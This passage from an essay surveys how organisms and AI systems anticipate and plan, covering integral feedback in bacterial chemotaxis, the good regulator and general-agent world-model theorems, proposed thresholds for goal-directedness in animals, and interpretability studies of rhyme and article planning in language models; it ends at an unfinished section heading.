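In 1976, Francis and Wonham proved the *internal model principle*, an exact engineering version of the idea that a controller must mirror what it controls. If a feedback controller has to cancel a whole class of disturbances completely, even when the system's properties vary somewhat, it must contain something that can generate disturbances of that class. Cancelling a regular oscillation requires an oscillator of the same frequency, and cancelling a constant push requires an *integrator*, which adds up past errors and holds the total.

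*E. coli*'s chemotaxis system contains an integrator. Let a be the activity of the enzyme attached to the receptors, and a\* its usual level. Attractant lowers the activity by an amount that depends on c, and the methyl groups on the receptors, m, raise it:

a = g(m − c)

dm/dt = k(a\* − a).

If the attractant jumps to a new constant level, the activity drops and the cell adds methyl groups. The number of methyl groups stops changing only when a = a\*, so the activity returns to its usual level whatever the values of g and k. This explains why, as Barkai, Alon, Surette and Leibler had found, the activity returns precisely even after large changes in protein amounts and reaction speeds. In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (2000), Yi, Huang and colleagues traced this precision to integral feedback.

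This works only if the cell removes the controlling molecule at a rate that doesn't depend on how much of it there is, as *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level* explains. Otherwise the record of past errors gradually fades, and the activity settles slightly off its usual level. In *E. coli*, the enzymes CheR and CheB add and remove the methyl groups. Hansen, Endres and Wingreen (2008), in *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli*, modelled these enzymes as working on neighbourhoods of five to seven receptor pairs at a time, and the model adapted precisely over several orders of magnitude of concentration.

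Once the system has settled, m = c + a\*/g, so the methyl groups match the effect of the attractant, apart from a constant. This is a model in the sense of the internal model principle, but it models a background that stays the same.

If the attractant instead increases steadily, so that c = vt, the methyl groups never catch up. The activity settles at a\* − v/k, below its usual level, for as long as the increase lasts. A second integrator would remove this error, but the error is useful because *E. coli* steers by the mismatch between its internal record, held in the methyl groups, and the actual concentration. Low activity means fewer tumbles, so the cell keeps swimming towards more attractant.

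The bacterium responds to proportional changes, according to *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology*, so an increase from 10 to 11 units has about the same effect as one from 100 to 110. *Trade-off between Responsiveness and Noise Suppression in Biomolecular System Responses* describes the whole network as essentially a Kalman filter, an algorithm that combines noisy measurements with assumptions about how the measured quantity usually changes. If that is right, the bacterium's assumptions about its surroundings are a few reaction rates, which natural selection has tuned.

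The table applies the three claims to the main cases.

| System | Carries information about the future | Mirrors something outside | Predicts effects of its actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* preparing for low oxygen or maltose | Yes, in a gut | No | No sign |
| Kai clock | Yes | Yes, the cycle of day and night | No sign |
| Chemotaxis | Yes | Yes, a constant background | No sign |
| *Paramecium* trained with vibration and shock | Yes, if the pairing continues | No sign | Not tested |

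Of the four, the Kai clock best mirrors the outside world. The link from warmth to respiration doesn't mirror anything. The internal model principle doesn't require it to, because the principle concerns controllers that remove an error completely, and this response doesn't correct an error.

Unlike the other three, the trained *Paramecium* gained its information within its own lifetime. But the shock came whatever the cell did, so the experiment couldn't show whether the cell knew anything about the effects of its behaviour.

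### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that anything that regulates well, including the brain, must contain a model. They did not prove this, so we can't use their argument to infer that a bacterium contains a model because it regulates successfully.

Conant and Ashby begin with a distinction that resembles the one between reaction and anticipation. A cow has a centre in its brain that makes the body generate more heat when the blood cools. But if you blow ice-cold air past the cow, its blood gets warmer without cooling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. Conant and Ashby call the brain centre's response *error-controlled* and the skin's *cause-controlled*. They point out that only cause-controlled regulation, which they associate with higher organisms, can in principle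 be perfect. *E. coli*'s response to warmth is similar, although warmth doesn't cause the oxygen to fall, since both result from an animal swallowing the cell.

In the theorem, a system is in some state s, the regulator takes an action r, and the two together determine an outcome z. The regulator is optimal if the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, meaning they vary as little as possible. If the regulator sometimes responds to the same state with r₁, which leads to z₁, and sometimes with r₂, which leads to a different outcome z₂, it isn't optimal, because it could reduce the variation by always producing whichever outcome is more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore produces a single outcome in each state, and the simplest optimal regulator also takes a single action in each state.

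The theorem proves only this. Conant and Ashby call the rule that assigns an action to each state a model of the system. A cell that makes one enzyme when oxygen is plentiful and another when it is scarce would have a "model" with two entries. A regulator that does the same thing in every state can also count as having a model. Success is measured by entropy, which depends only on how varied the outcomes are, so a regulator that killed the cell every time would count as perfectly successful.

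Conant and Ashby acknowledge that a regulator can be optimal without being a model, but say such regulators are needlessly complex. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* reports that their paper has over 1,700 citations and that people still debate whether it shows what its title claims.

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth set out to repair the theorem. The original proof assumes that the regulator observes the system's state directly, so it never has to infer it. Wentworth instead gives the regulator incomplete evidence about the state. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it first calculated the probability of each possible state and used only those probabilities to choose its action. It need not actually perform this calculation.

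Wentworth adds a second stage to force the regulator to store the probabilities. The regulator gets some evidence first, and only later gets the input that specifies which of many tasks it must perform. Storing information takes resources, so the regulator keeps as little as it can while still making the best decision in every task.

Suppose the early evidence puts the chance of low oxygen at either 60 or 90 percent. If the cell only has to decide later whether to prepare, and preparing is beneficial above 30 percent, it should prepare in both cases and doesn't need to remember which one it is in. Now suppose it may also have to decide whether to shut down oxygen respiration completely, which is beneficial only above 75 percent. It then has to remember whether the chance was 60 or 90 percent. If there are enough possible decisions, each with a different threshold, the cell has to store the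 probability itself.

This is a much better argument for a model. (A later post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, also allows the outcome to depend partly on chance.) But the argument requires optimal decisions and a wide range of possible tasks. Storing information does use up a bacterium's resources, but a link from one cue to one response serves only one task.

### Beliefs that an observer supplies

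Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved that an observer can *interpret* every good regulator as having a model.

Let x be the state of the regulator and y the state of its environment. The observer decides which combinations of the two are acceptable. The regulator is good if there is a set R of acceptable combinations that the pair never leaves once it is in one of them. The observer can then say that a regulator in state x believes the environment to be in one of the states

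ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently. If the regulator starts with a true belief, then after each action and observation the environment is in one of the states its new belief allows.

Suppose a bacterium cycles repeatedly from the outside world to a mouth, then to a gut, and back outside. It is prepared for low oxygen when warm and unprepared when cool. The only unacceptable combination is an unprepared cell in a gut. R then contains three combinations: unprepared outside, prepared in a mouth, and prepared in a gut. On this interpretation, a prepared cell believes that it is inside an animal, in either a mouth or a gut.

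The observer supplied the list of places and their order, and the cell contributed only two states, so this doesn't show that the cell represents where it is. Virgo and colleagues point out that the theorem also applies to a doorstop, which has only one state and so can be assigned only one unchanging belief. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. Many systems fall between the two, and they leave open how to measure where. A single response with two states seems much closer to the doorstop.

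### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

The strongest result about world models comes from AI research. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, showed that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, an outsider can work out the real probabilities in its environment from its choices alone. They make three main assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change. The agent sees the state and has at least two actions.
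- An outsider can give the agent goals. A goal is a sequence of steps to complete in order, or a choice between several sequences. Its *depth*, n, is the number of steps in the longest one.
- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An agent with δ = 0 is perfect.

A world model here is a set of estimates of the probabilities P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem guarantees that the error in each estimate P̂ is no more than

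|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The mouse on ice shows how the procedure works. When it aims right, it slides right with probability 0.75 and left otherwise, and it can always walk back and try again. To find out this probability from the mouse's choices, you offer it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

1. It aims right on its first move. Then, in ten tries at aiming right, it slides right *at most* k times.
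2. It aims left on its first move. Then, in ten tries at aiming right, it slides right *more than* k times.

The first move reveals which option the mouse has chosen and doesn't count as one of the ten tries. If k = 7, "more than 7" has a 53 percent chance and "at most 7" has 47 percent, so a perfect mouse aims left. If k = 8, "at most 8" has a 76 percent chance, so it aims right. Because the mouse switches at 8, the procedure estimates the probability as (8 − ½)/10 = 0.75, which is exactly right, partly by luck. With ten tries, which make a goal of depth 21, the theorem guarantees only that the error is below about 0.14, or about 0.014 with 1,000 tries.

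A less competent mouse gives a less precise estimate. If δ = 0.2, it may choose either option at k = 7, because 47 percent is more than four-fifths of 53 percent. But it still has to choose correctly at 6 and 8, so the estimate is either 0.65 or 0.75. Even with δ = 0.9, the error over 1,000 tries can't exceed about 0.043. An agent that often fails at very long tasks can therefore still reveal an accurate model, as long as its success rate stays above some fixed fraction of the best possible.

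For a rare outcome with a probability of 0.001, the permitted error with 1,000 tries is about as large as the probability itself, so the agent may not know that the outcome is possible.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. With the longest goals, the average error was 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience and 0.031 for agents trained on 10,000. The procedure worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. But all these agents planned with an explicit model that they had learned, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model that is already there. The claim that agents built without an explicit model must also contain a world model depends on the proof.

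The theorem also doesn't show where the model is or whether the agent uses it to plan. This procedure uses only the agent's choices, whereas researchers who look for world models inside neural networks examine the networks' internal activity.

### One-step goals, random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues also proved that agents that pursue only one-step goals don't need a world model. If you ask the mouse to be on the right after its next move, it aims right. This shows that aiming right is at least as good as aiming left, but the chances of success could be 75 percent against 25, or 51 against 49. They could even be equal, in which case either choice is perfect. No set of one-step choices can rule out any value of a particular probability.

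The original theorem covers only agents that choose without randomness and see the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. Agents that choose with some randomness still reveal the probabilities if δ is below ½. At ½, an agent could meet the standard by tossing a coin for every choice, and its choices would then reveal nothing about the probabilities.

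Cifuentes also found that much simpler goals are enough. You could ask the mouse to choose between sliding right r times in a row and sliding left s times. A perfect mouse prefers four slides to the right over one to the left, because 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32 is more than 0.25, but it prefers one slide to the left over five to the right, because 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24 is less than 0.25. These two choices alone show that the probability of sliding right is between about 0.72 and 0.75.

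The extension to hidden states is less impressive than it sounds. Even an agent that sees nothing can achieve these goals by wandering at random, because there is no time limit. It needs knowledge only for its first move, when it chooses the more likely option. The goals also refer to the true states of the environment, so an agent can achieve a goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent in a world where every state looked the same could perform perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities. A bacterium, which senses very little of its surroundings, is closer to that case.

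### From "it anticipates" to "it has a world model"

The general-agents theorem doesn't show that a cell that prepares for low oxygen must have a model that predicts low oxygen. The theorem applies only to agents that can pursue many different goals, each with many steps. A warmed *E. coli* has one inherited response to one cue, and you can't give it a new goal and watch what it chooses.

The cell's response reveals only a little about its environment. If selection preserved the response because it increased fitness, then pb > c in the environment where the cell evolved. With the invented numbers used earlier, this means that oxygen fell after more than 30 percent of warm spells. The response provides only one such comparison, too few to determine a probability as the mouse's many choices do. The cell also doesn't affect whether oxygen falls, so the 30 percent figure gives no information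 about the effects of the cell's actions.

Depth counts the steps that an agent has to complete in order, regardless of how long it has to wait. Maltose may arrive hours after the cell starts preparing for it, but preparing once for one later event still has a depth of one. The main theorem guarantees nothing at that depth, and the result for one-step goals covers only goals that the agent has to reach on its next move. Neither theorem settles whether an agent with one distant goal needs a model. Even where a theorem shows that a model is unnecessary, the agent could still have one.

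**Could the model be in the lineage?** A lineage has been through many environments, and its genome carries information about those that recur. It can also correct itself, as the loss of the early maltose response suggests, but it does so by trial and error. It cannot predict what a mutation will do before some cell carries it, as a world model would allow. Couce suggests that regulatory networks have evolved so that single mutations tend to make useful combinations of changes, which may be the closest a lineage comes to such prediction.

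Richens and colleagues suggest that animals may have evolved world models because they had to succeed at new tasks on the first attempt, when failure could mean death. A bacterial population faces less of this pressure because it can lose most of its cells and grow back from the rest.

A better reply is that the model could be in the whole regulatory network. Tagkopoulos and colleagues say that their simulated networks formed internal models, and a real cell responds to far more cues than those networks did. Its many responses together also come closer to meeting Wentworth's condition that a regulator must be ready for many tasks. But they could simply be separate rules, each of which evolved because it helped in a recurring situation.

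An experiment could test whether the network stores a fact in one place and uses it for several responses. Suppose warmth triggers several responses that are useful in a gut, including preparing for low oxygen. Researchers could evolve the bacterium in conditions where warmth no longer precedes low oxygen, then check whether its other responses to warmth have also weakened, even though there was no selection pressure to change them. If they have, the responses probably share an internal signal that stands for being in a gut.

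Even that wouldn't show that the cell can predict the effects of its actions. To show this, a cell would have to pass a test like the one Adams and Dickinson gave their rats, and the conditioning experiments on *Paramecium* and *Stentor* didn't include one.

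## Whether there is a threshold

Rats pass that test, and nobody has reported giving a version of it to a single cell. It is tempting to conclude that goal-directedness begins somewhere between the two. But talk of a threshold usually combines three claims:

- The abilities come in an order, so that any organism with a later one also has the earlier ones.
- The order has sharp steps, where a new ability appears rather than an old one getting stronger.
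- Goal-directedness begins at one of these steps.

You can accept some of these claims without the others. A sapling always reaches one metre before two, but nothing new happens at either height. Water changes sharply when it boils, but it does not acquire a goal.

### Ladders

The philosopher Daniel Dennett built the best-known ladder by asking where a creature does its trial and error. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, describes its four levels:

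1. Darwinian creatures adapt only through mutation and natural selection.
2. Skinnerian creatures also try things out during their own lives and repeat what works.
3. Popperian creatures try actions out in their heads first and discard the bad ones.
4. Gregorian creatures use language and other social tools to draw on what others have found out.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, has a six-level version. At the first level you do what worked for your ancestors, and at the second what worked for you. At the third you copy others like you who were in a similar situation, and at the fourth you choose the plan that works best in your imagination. At the fifth you also learn from experience how to think, for example how many options to consider before acting. At the sixth you pick up ways of thinking by copying other people or by imagining how well a new way would work. The number of levels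 depends partly on how finely the author divides them. One reader objected that copying a way of thinking is much easier than inventing a better one, so the sixth level should be two, and Kokotajlo agreed.

Godfrey-Smith checks Dennett's order against what animals can do. He adds a level for animals that learn that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs did, but don't learn from the results of their own actions. The findings of a 2013 review of learning in invertebrates fit this order. Bees, crabs and crickets learn both associations and from consequences. Spiders, wasps and the group of worms that includes earthworms learn associations, but the review found no reports that they learn from consequences.

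A plausible reason for this is that learning from consequences takes more machinery than linking two stimuli. Suppose one neuron responds to food and sets off a second neuron, which triggers salivation. A third neuron responds to a bell and has a weak link to the second. If that link gets stronger whenever the two neurons it connects fire together, the bell will eventually trigger salivation on its own. To learn from consequences, an animal has to register how an action turned out and let that change how often it repeats the action.

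Above this level, the abilities no longer follow a single order. Bees can learn to choose the larger of two objects and apply the rule to new sizes. Tortoises and stingrays can imitate. Someone who sees the wind shake fruit from a branch may realise that they could shake the branch themselves. Two-year-old children passed a test of this kind of insight that New Caledonian crows failed. None of these abilities seems to require the others, so Godfrey-Smith draws a tower with a network of branches on top.

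Even the tower relies on failures to find certain abilities, which don't prove that those abilities are absent. The 2013 review found learning from consequences only in animals with a left and a right side. In a later experiment, box jellyfish, which are radially symmetrical, learned to avoid collisions, so they may be an exception. This is uncertain because researchers could train the jellyfish's isolated eye structures just by pairing grey bars with electrical pulses, which looks like ordinary association rather than learning from consequences.

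### Lines drawn higher up

In *The Evolution of Agency*, the psychologist Tomasello describes agents as feedback control systems that pursue goals, decide how best to pursue them in the current situation and monitor how the action is going. He thinks goal-directed agency began with early vertebrates, and more advanced kinds followed in mammals, apes and humans. According to emptywheel's *Free Will Agency and Evolution* (2023), a summary of his book, he uses lizards to represent the first goal-directed agents and counts the roundworm *C. elegans* as a non-agent. emptywheel's *Goal-Directed Agency and Intentional Agency* explains the contrast by how the two animals feed. The worm moves about and food either enters its mouth or doesn't, while a lizard has to leave its hiding place, go where the insects are and pick one out.

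"No agency" seems too harsh a label for a worm that returns to the arm of a maze where it used to find food. Tomasello's scheme also covers only the ancestors of humans, so it leaves out bees and octopuses and goes straight from a worm to a lizard. With a gap that wide, the ability would appear to jump even if it had increased smoothly.

Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, propose a line for cognition rather than for goal-directedness. They imagine three versions of a creature like *E. coli*:

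- The first compares the food it senses now with what it sensed a moment ago, and swims on or tumbles accordingly.
- The second also has an internal clock. If its surroundings become cold and thick every night, so that swimming takes more energy, it can come to schedule its most demanding work for the day. It will start work at the usual time even on an unusually cold morning.
- The third can work out what would happen if it acted differently. Suppose sunlight dries up patches of food, so that tumbling off to a new place is riskier in a sunny world than in a shady one. The creature can simulate both worlds, judge which is more like the real one and choose its action to suit.

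Corcoran and colleagues count only the third as cognitive, because only it can detach itself from the present. It is close to Dennett's Popperian creature, and it needs a full world model, one that covers the effects of its actions.

They consider matching the three creatures to, respectively, bacteria; reptiles and fish; and rodents, primates and birds of the crow family. But they point out that bacteria don't fit, because the kind of anticipation seen in *E. coli* already goes beyond the first creature, as perhaps every living thing does. Their tentative scheme also places reptiles below the line for cognition, although Tomasello's first example of a goal-directed agent is a reptile.

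### How a marker argument works

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka looked for a marker, an observable sign that the evolutionary transition from non-conscious to conscious life has already happened. Their marker is *unlimited associative learning*. An animal with this ability can learn the value of new combinations of stimuli or actions, and can build further associations on what it has learned. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020) present this proposal in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*.

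Ginsburg and Jablonka start from a list of features that researchers with different theories agree are typical of consciousness. They then look for one ability that an animal could have only if all those features were present and working together, so that an experimenter who finds the ability can infer the features. Birch (2019), in *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, reports that on this basis they attribute consciousness to all vertebrates, many arthropods and some cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses.

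Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka use unlimited associative learning only as a positive marker of consciousness. In *The learning-consciousness connection*, their reply to critics, they decline to add a negative marker, so an animal that lacks this kind of learning might still be conscious.

A marker for goal-directedness could work in the same way, and the best candidate is the experiment in which rats stop pressing a lever for food that has become disgusting. An animal that passes has very probably combined what it knows about its action with how much it wants the result. Failure is much less informative, because rats with long training keep pressing even though they are the same kind of animal as the rats that stop. Using the test to sort animals into those that can pursue goals and those that can't would put some rats in the wrong group.

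### The case for a gradual scale

Lyon (2015) argues in *The cognitive cell* that bacteria already have a basic cognitive toolkit of eight abilities: perception, valuing what they perceive, behaviour, memory, learning, anticipation, combining signals to make decisions, and communication. She thinks biologists should study cognition the way they study respiration, without measuring every species against humans. In studying respiration, they followed the evidence and found that cells everywhere share its central chemistry.

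Disagreement about thresholds is partly about definitions, and Lyon gives a broad and a narrow one for each ability. Anticipation in the broad sense means changing behaviour because one event is likely to follow another, while the narrow sense includes planning. Learning in the broad sense is any change in behaviour that comes from experience, while the narrow sense requires at least Pavlovian conditioning. *E. coli* anticipates in the broad sense but shows no sign of planning.

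The comparison of memory with respiration also supports Lyon's argument less than it seems to. Bacteria and animals both respire by oxidising the same molecule, NADH. The signalling behind memory works on similar principles in both, but Lyon acknowledges that the main molecules differ.

Other gradualists propose a single scale. The biologist Michael Levin ranks living things by how large a goal they can pursue, in both space and time. A bacterium's goals are close by and a few moments away, while a person may work for something that will happen after their death. In *A Continuum of Intentionality*, Sims similarly measures how far into the future the contents of an internal state can reach when they guide behaviour.

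The philosopher Fred Adams counts behaviour as cognitive only if it comes from states with conceptual content. Sims replies that this threshold looks arbitrary, because cognitive scientists study a lot of behaviour that doesn't meet it. This is a fair criticism of Adams's threshold, but it doesn't show that there is no better one.

The cyanobacterium that prepares for winter is a difficult case for any scale based on time. It would rank above the rat at the lever, because the cold it prepares for may be days or even months away, while the rat's food arrives almost immediately. The scale could be fixed by counting only goals that the individual can revise when circumstances change. But that would bring back something like a threshold, because an organism either can revise a goal or can't.

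Dodig-Crnkovic (2026), in *Anticipation, memory, and top-down causation in living systems*, argues that anticipation comes in degrees and always depends on memory. She also writes that nervous systems brought "a qualitative transformation", because they can model many sorts of event, while most other kinds of biological memory deal with only one. These claims are compatible, since many small increases can add up to a large difference, but someone looking for a threshold could still count this transformation as one.

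### When abilities come apart

Psychologists call it a dissociation when one ability is present without another. Sims (2022), in *Many Paths to Anticipatory Behavior*, gives a reason to expect dissociations: organisms can come to anticipate by at least four routes. These are random mutation and selection, inheritance from parents without a change in the DNA sequence, associative learning, and the Baldwin effect, in which individuals first learn a behaviour and selection later makes it innate. Sims notes that bacteria, yeast and slime moulds anticipate even though there is no good evidence that they learn associations.

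Several of the cases described earlier are dissociations:

- *E. coli* prepares for maltose without having learned anything in its own lifetime.
- Cyanobacteria prepare for cold weather without a nervous system.
- *Stentor* learns to ignore a tap, which is learning without anticipation.
- Sheffield's dogs learned to expect food but could not use the fact that salivating cost them the food, which is learning without planning.

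Nearly all of this is compatible with a ladder of abilities. If the abilities come in an order, some organisms should have the lower ones without the higher ones. An organism with a higher ability but not a lower one would refute the order, such as an animal that plans but can't learn, or one that learns associations but has no inherited anticipation. Nobody has reported either. The second would be very hard to recognise, because you would have to show that none of the animal's inherited responses prepares it for anything. Nobody has shown that *Stentor* lacks inherited anticipation, so it isn't a counterexample.

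The same cases count more strongly against the idea of a single scale. If anticipation, learning and planning were one ability in different amounts, an organism that anticipates well should learn at least a little. The cyanobacterium keeps accurate time and responds to the seasons, but nothing in its known machinery would let it learn a new cue.

The ladder has one rung for inherited responses and another for learned ones, so it has no obvious place for a response that is acquired during life and then inherited. One bacterial defence works this way. Dodig-Crnkovic describes how bacteria store pieces of DNA from invading viruses in their own genome, in a region called CRISPR, and use them to recognise and destroy the same virus later. The bacterium acquires this record during its own life, as a learner would, but the record is DNA, so its descendants inherit it. Godfrey-Smith mentions a 2014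 report of something similar in mice, whose offspring and grand-offspring inherited their learned fear of an odour, though he cautions that this assumes the finding holds up.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give each agent a profile on seven dimensions, including representation, goal-directedness, planning, learning and autonomy, rather than ranking agents on one scale. A sponge larva can swim towards light, avoid threats and find a place to settle, but it can't plan, so its profile is low. Types of agent would then be clusters of similar profiles. This approach fits the dissociations better than a ladder or a single scale does, but it is also harder to prove wrong because it allows every possible combination of abilities.

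### Steps in the organism and steps in the test

Most evidence for sharp steps comes from tests that an organism either passes or fails, and such tests can make a gradual difference look like a step. Dennett sometimes counts an animal as Popperian if it uses any information from its surroundings to filter its actions before trying them, which would include fish. Godfrey-Smith objects that this standard would also include animals that only learn associations, and he requires an animal to assess the consequences of an action before taking it. Humans meet this stricter standard, and some mammals and birds may. Whether fish count as Popperian therefore depends on which standard is used.

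Statistical significance is another pass mark. Suppose, for illustration, that training raises an animal's chance of responding to a cue from 20 to 30 percent. An experiment with 20 trained and 20 untrained animals would find a significant difference only about one time in ten. With 500 in each group, it would find one about 95 percent of the time. A species could therefore move from "cannot learn" to "can learn" only because a later experiment used more animals.

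Averages have the opposite effect and can hide a real step. When a dish of *Stentor* is tapped once a minute, the average response declines smoothly, but many cells switch abruptly at different times. An experimenter who counts the dish as habituated once half the cells have stopped contracting will find a step at that tap, although nothing special happens then. Even the steps in individual cells aren't a fixed property of the species, since they were less abrupt when the taps came further apart.

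The evolution of learning could look like this too. Godfrey-Smith thinks learning from consequences probably evolved several times. Each lineage might have acquired it quite suddenly, but at a different time and to a different extent, so a chart of all animals would show a gradual rise in learning.

Some thresholds belong to the system itself, and the simple chemical circuit for learning described earlier has one. When the cue arrives alone after training, the circuit's memory fades if ku² is below δ and grows if it is above, where u is the strength of the cue, k sets how fast the memory builds up, and δ is the rate of breakdown. If u and δ are both 1, the memory shrinks by about a tenth per unit of time when k is 0.9 and grows by about a tenth when k is 1.1. A small change in one reaction rate, which a single mutation might cause, can therefore make the memory grow instead of fade.

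This suggests that researchers can tell the two kinds of step apart by changing the pass mark. A step that comes from the pass mark moves with it, while the change in the circuit stays at k = 1 however strong a memory has to be for the experimenter to count it. Researchers could check the larger steps on the ladders in the same way by grading performance instead of recording passes and failures, but the evidence for those steps is still mostly lists of which species have passed.

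### The candidate lines compared

Even if some steps are real, the facts about them don't determine which one is the start of goal-directedness. On the organisational account, a bacterium that swims towards food is already goal-directed. Heyes and Dickinson set a much higher threshold, requiring a desire and a belief about the action. *Cognitive science meets the mark of the cognitive* discusses a similar disagreement about cognition. Corcoran and colleagues require an organism to consider alternatives to what is actually happening, while Sims and Kiverstein require only regulation that prepares the body for what is coming. Both sides use the same mathematical theory of how organisms predict and act, so the theory doesn't settle where the threshold is.

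The table covers the main candidates. "Not shown" includes organisms that nobody has tested properly.

| Candidate line | Shown or likely | Not shown | How secure the placement is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited anticipation | *E. coli*, yeast, cyanobacteria | No clear example | Good for those that have it; possibly all life does |
| Associative learning | Most animal groups tested, including *C. elegans* and a sea anemone | Bacteria, yeast, slime moulds | Good for animals; disputed for *Paramecium*, *Stentor* and amoebae |
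| Learning from consequences | Rats, bees, crabs, crickets | Spiders, wasps, most worms | Moderate; the box jellyfish and *C. elegans* are unclear |
| Unlimited associative learning | Vertebrates, many arthropods, some cephalopods | Single cells, jellyfish | Moderate, and it is a marker for consciousness rather than for goals |
| Flexible pursuit of a goal, in Tomasello's sense | Lizards and other vertebrates | *C. elegans* | Weak, because the scheme skips the animals in between |
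| Acting on an outcome's current value | Rats after brief training | Bacteria and other single cells | Good for rats; crickets have passed only a Pavlovian version |
| Weighing actions not taken | Humans; perhaps rodents, other primates and crows | Bacteria, fish, reptiles | Weak for every animal except humans |

The last row is unsettled, as the evidence on crows shows. Corcoran and colleagues list the crow family among the animals with evidence of sensitivity to alternatives, while the New Caledonian crows in Godfrey-Smith's example failed to see that they could produce an effect themselves. The studies tested different species on different tasks, so both results could be right. A crow may be able to consider some actions it hasn't taken and not others, in which case the same animal would fall on both sides of the threshold.

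## Anticipation and planning measured in AI systems

Language models are designed to anticipate text. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train it on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the network gives every possible next token a probability, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

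From the first step, training rewards a model for predicting what comes next, so it is unsurprising that a finished model anticipates. Bare anticipation therefore couldn't mark the threshold where goal-directedness begins.

Most of this anticipation resembles the inherited kind, because a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. But a language model can also pick up a pattern from the text it is given. If a made-up word appears several times, each time followed by a colour, the model will start to predict a colour after it. This is closer to learning within a lifetime, although the model loses the pattern when the text is gone.

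Predicting text is mostly passive, like a clock that predicts dawn. However, Zhu points out that text describes many actions and their consequences. A network is trained to predict a result from an action when it reads a story in which someone drops a glass and it breaks, and to infer the action when the story starts with the broken glass. This training could therefore teach the network something about the effects of actions.

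### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Language models write one token at a time, but in 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme before it starts a line of verse, rather than near the end of the line. They gave it a line ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "like a starving rabbit". Inside the network they identified *features*, patterns of activity that go with particular concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts that when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead.

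The researchers also added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems. In 70 percent of cases, the model wrote a line that ended in the corresponding word. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, though their tools may have missed some.

These interventions test for causes, as deleting a gene does. Reading a future word from the network's activity without intervening would be weaker evidence. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) explain why with a program that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. You could predict its output far ahead, even though it isn't planning. They count something as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word (*forward planning*) and also makes it choose earlier words that lead up to it (*backward planning*).

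Their simplest test uses "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an" only because "accountant" follows. They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a", while the largest wrote "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that needed it. Features for "accountant" were active before the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", strengthening these features fivefold made "an" much more likely.

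When a model chooses "an", it is preparing for a later event, but that event is its own next word. Low oxygen, by contrast, reaches a bacterium whatever the bacterium does. These experiments therefore test whether a model prepares for its own later actions. They don't show whether it prepares for events in the world.

Rhymes were harder for the Qwen-3 models. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 first lines to rhyme with, and the largest model succeeded about 60 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced the models' internal representation of the first line's end sound with that of a different sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40 percent of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did, so the models did little backward planning.

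Even "forward planning" may overstate what the network does here. Hanna and Ameisen found that near the end of the second line, the network retrieves the sound it has to match from the end of the first line. A network that did only this would also change its rhyme if someone changed the stored sound, even though it had prepared nothing before it needed the rhyme.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports a result that fits this explanation. In tests across 8,640 lines, changing the activity at the line break in small models with public parameters did not redirect the rhyme in any setting. The change strongly affected the next token, but its effect had faded six words later. The same change did redirect the rhyme when the researchers made it just before the rhyming word.

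By contrast, *What's the plan?* (2026) presents evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The two studies may have reached different results partly because they examined different positions in the text. A model has to represent the sound of the first line's ending at that position whether or not it is planning, but it doesn't have to do so at the line break that follows.

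Model size seems to matter. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) describes an experiment with *linear probes*, simple formulas that researchers fit to read information from a network's activity. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, reading the rhyming word from activity at the line break gave a clear advantage only in the largest model of each family. For every model with 8 billion parameters or fewer, the measured advantage was statistically compatible with zero.

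The "a" and "an" results suggest a gradual increase, which the cutoff for statistical significance can make look like a threshold. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters often failed, but strengthening their "accountant" features helped them too, so they already had part of the mechanism.

### Routes inside a puzzle-solving network

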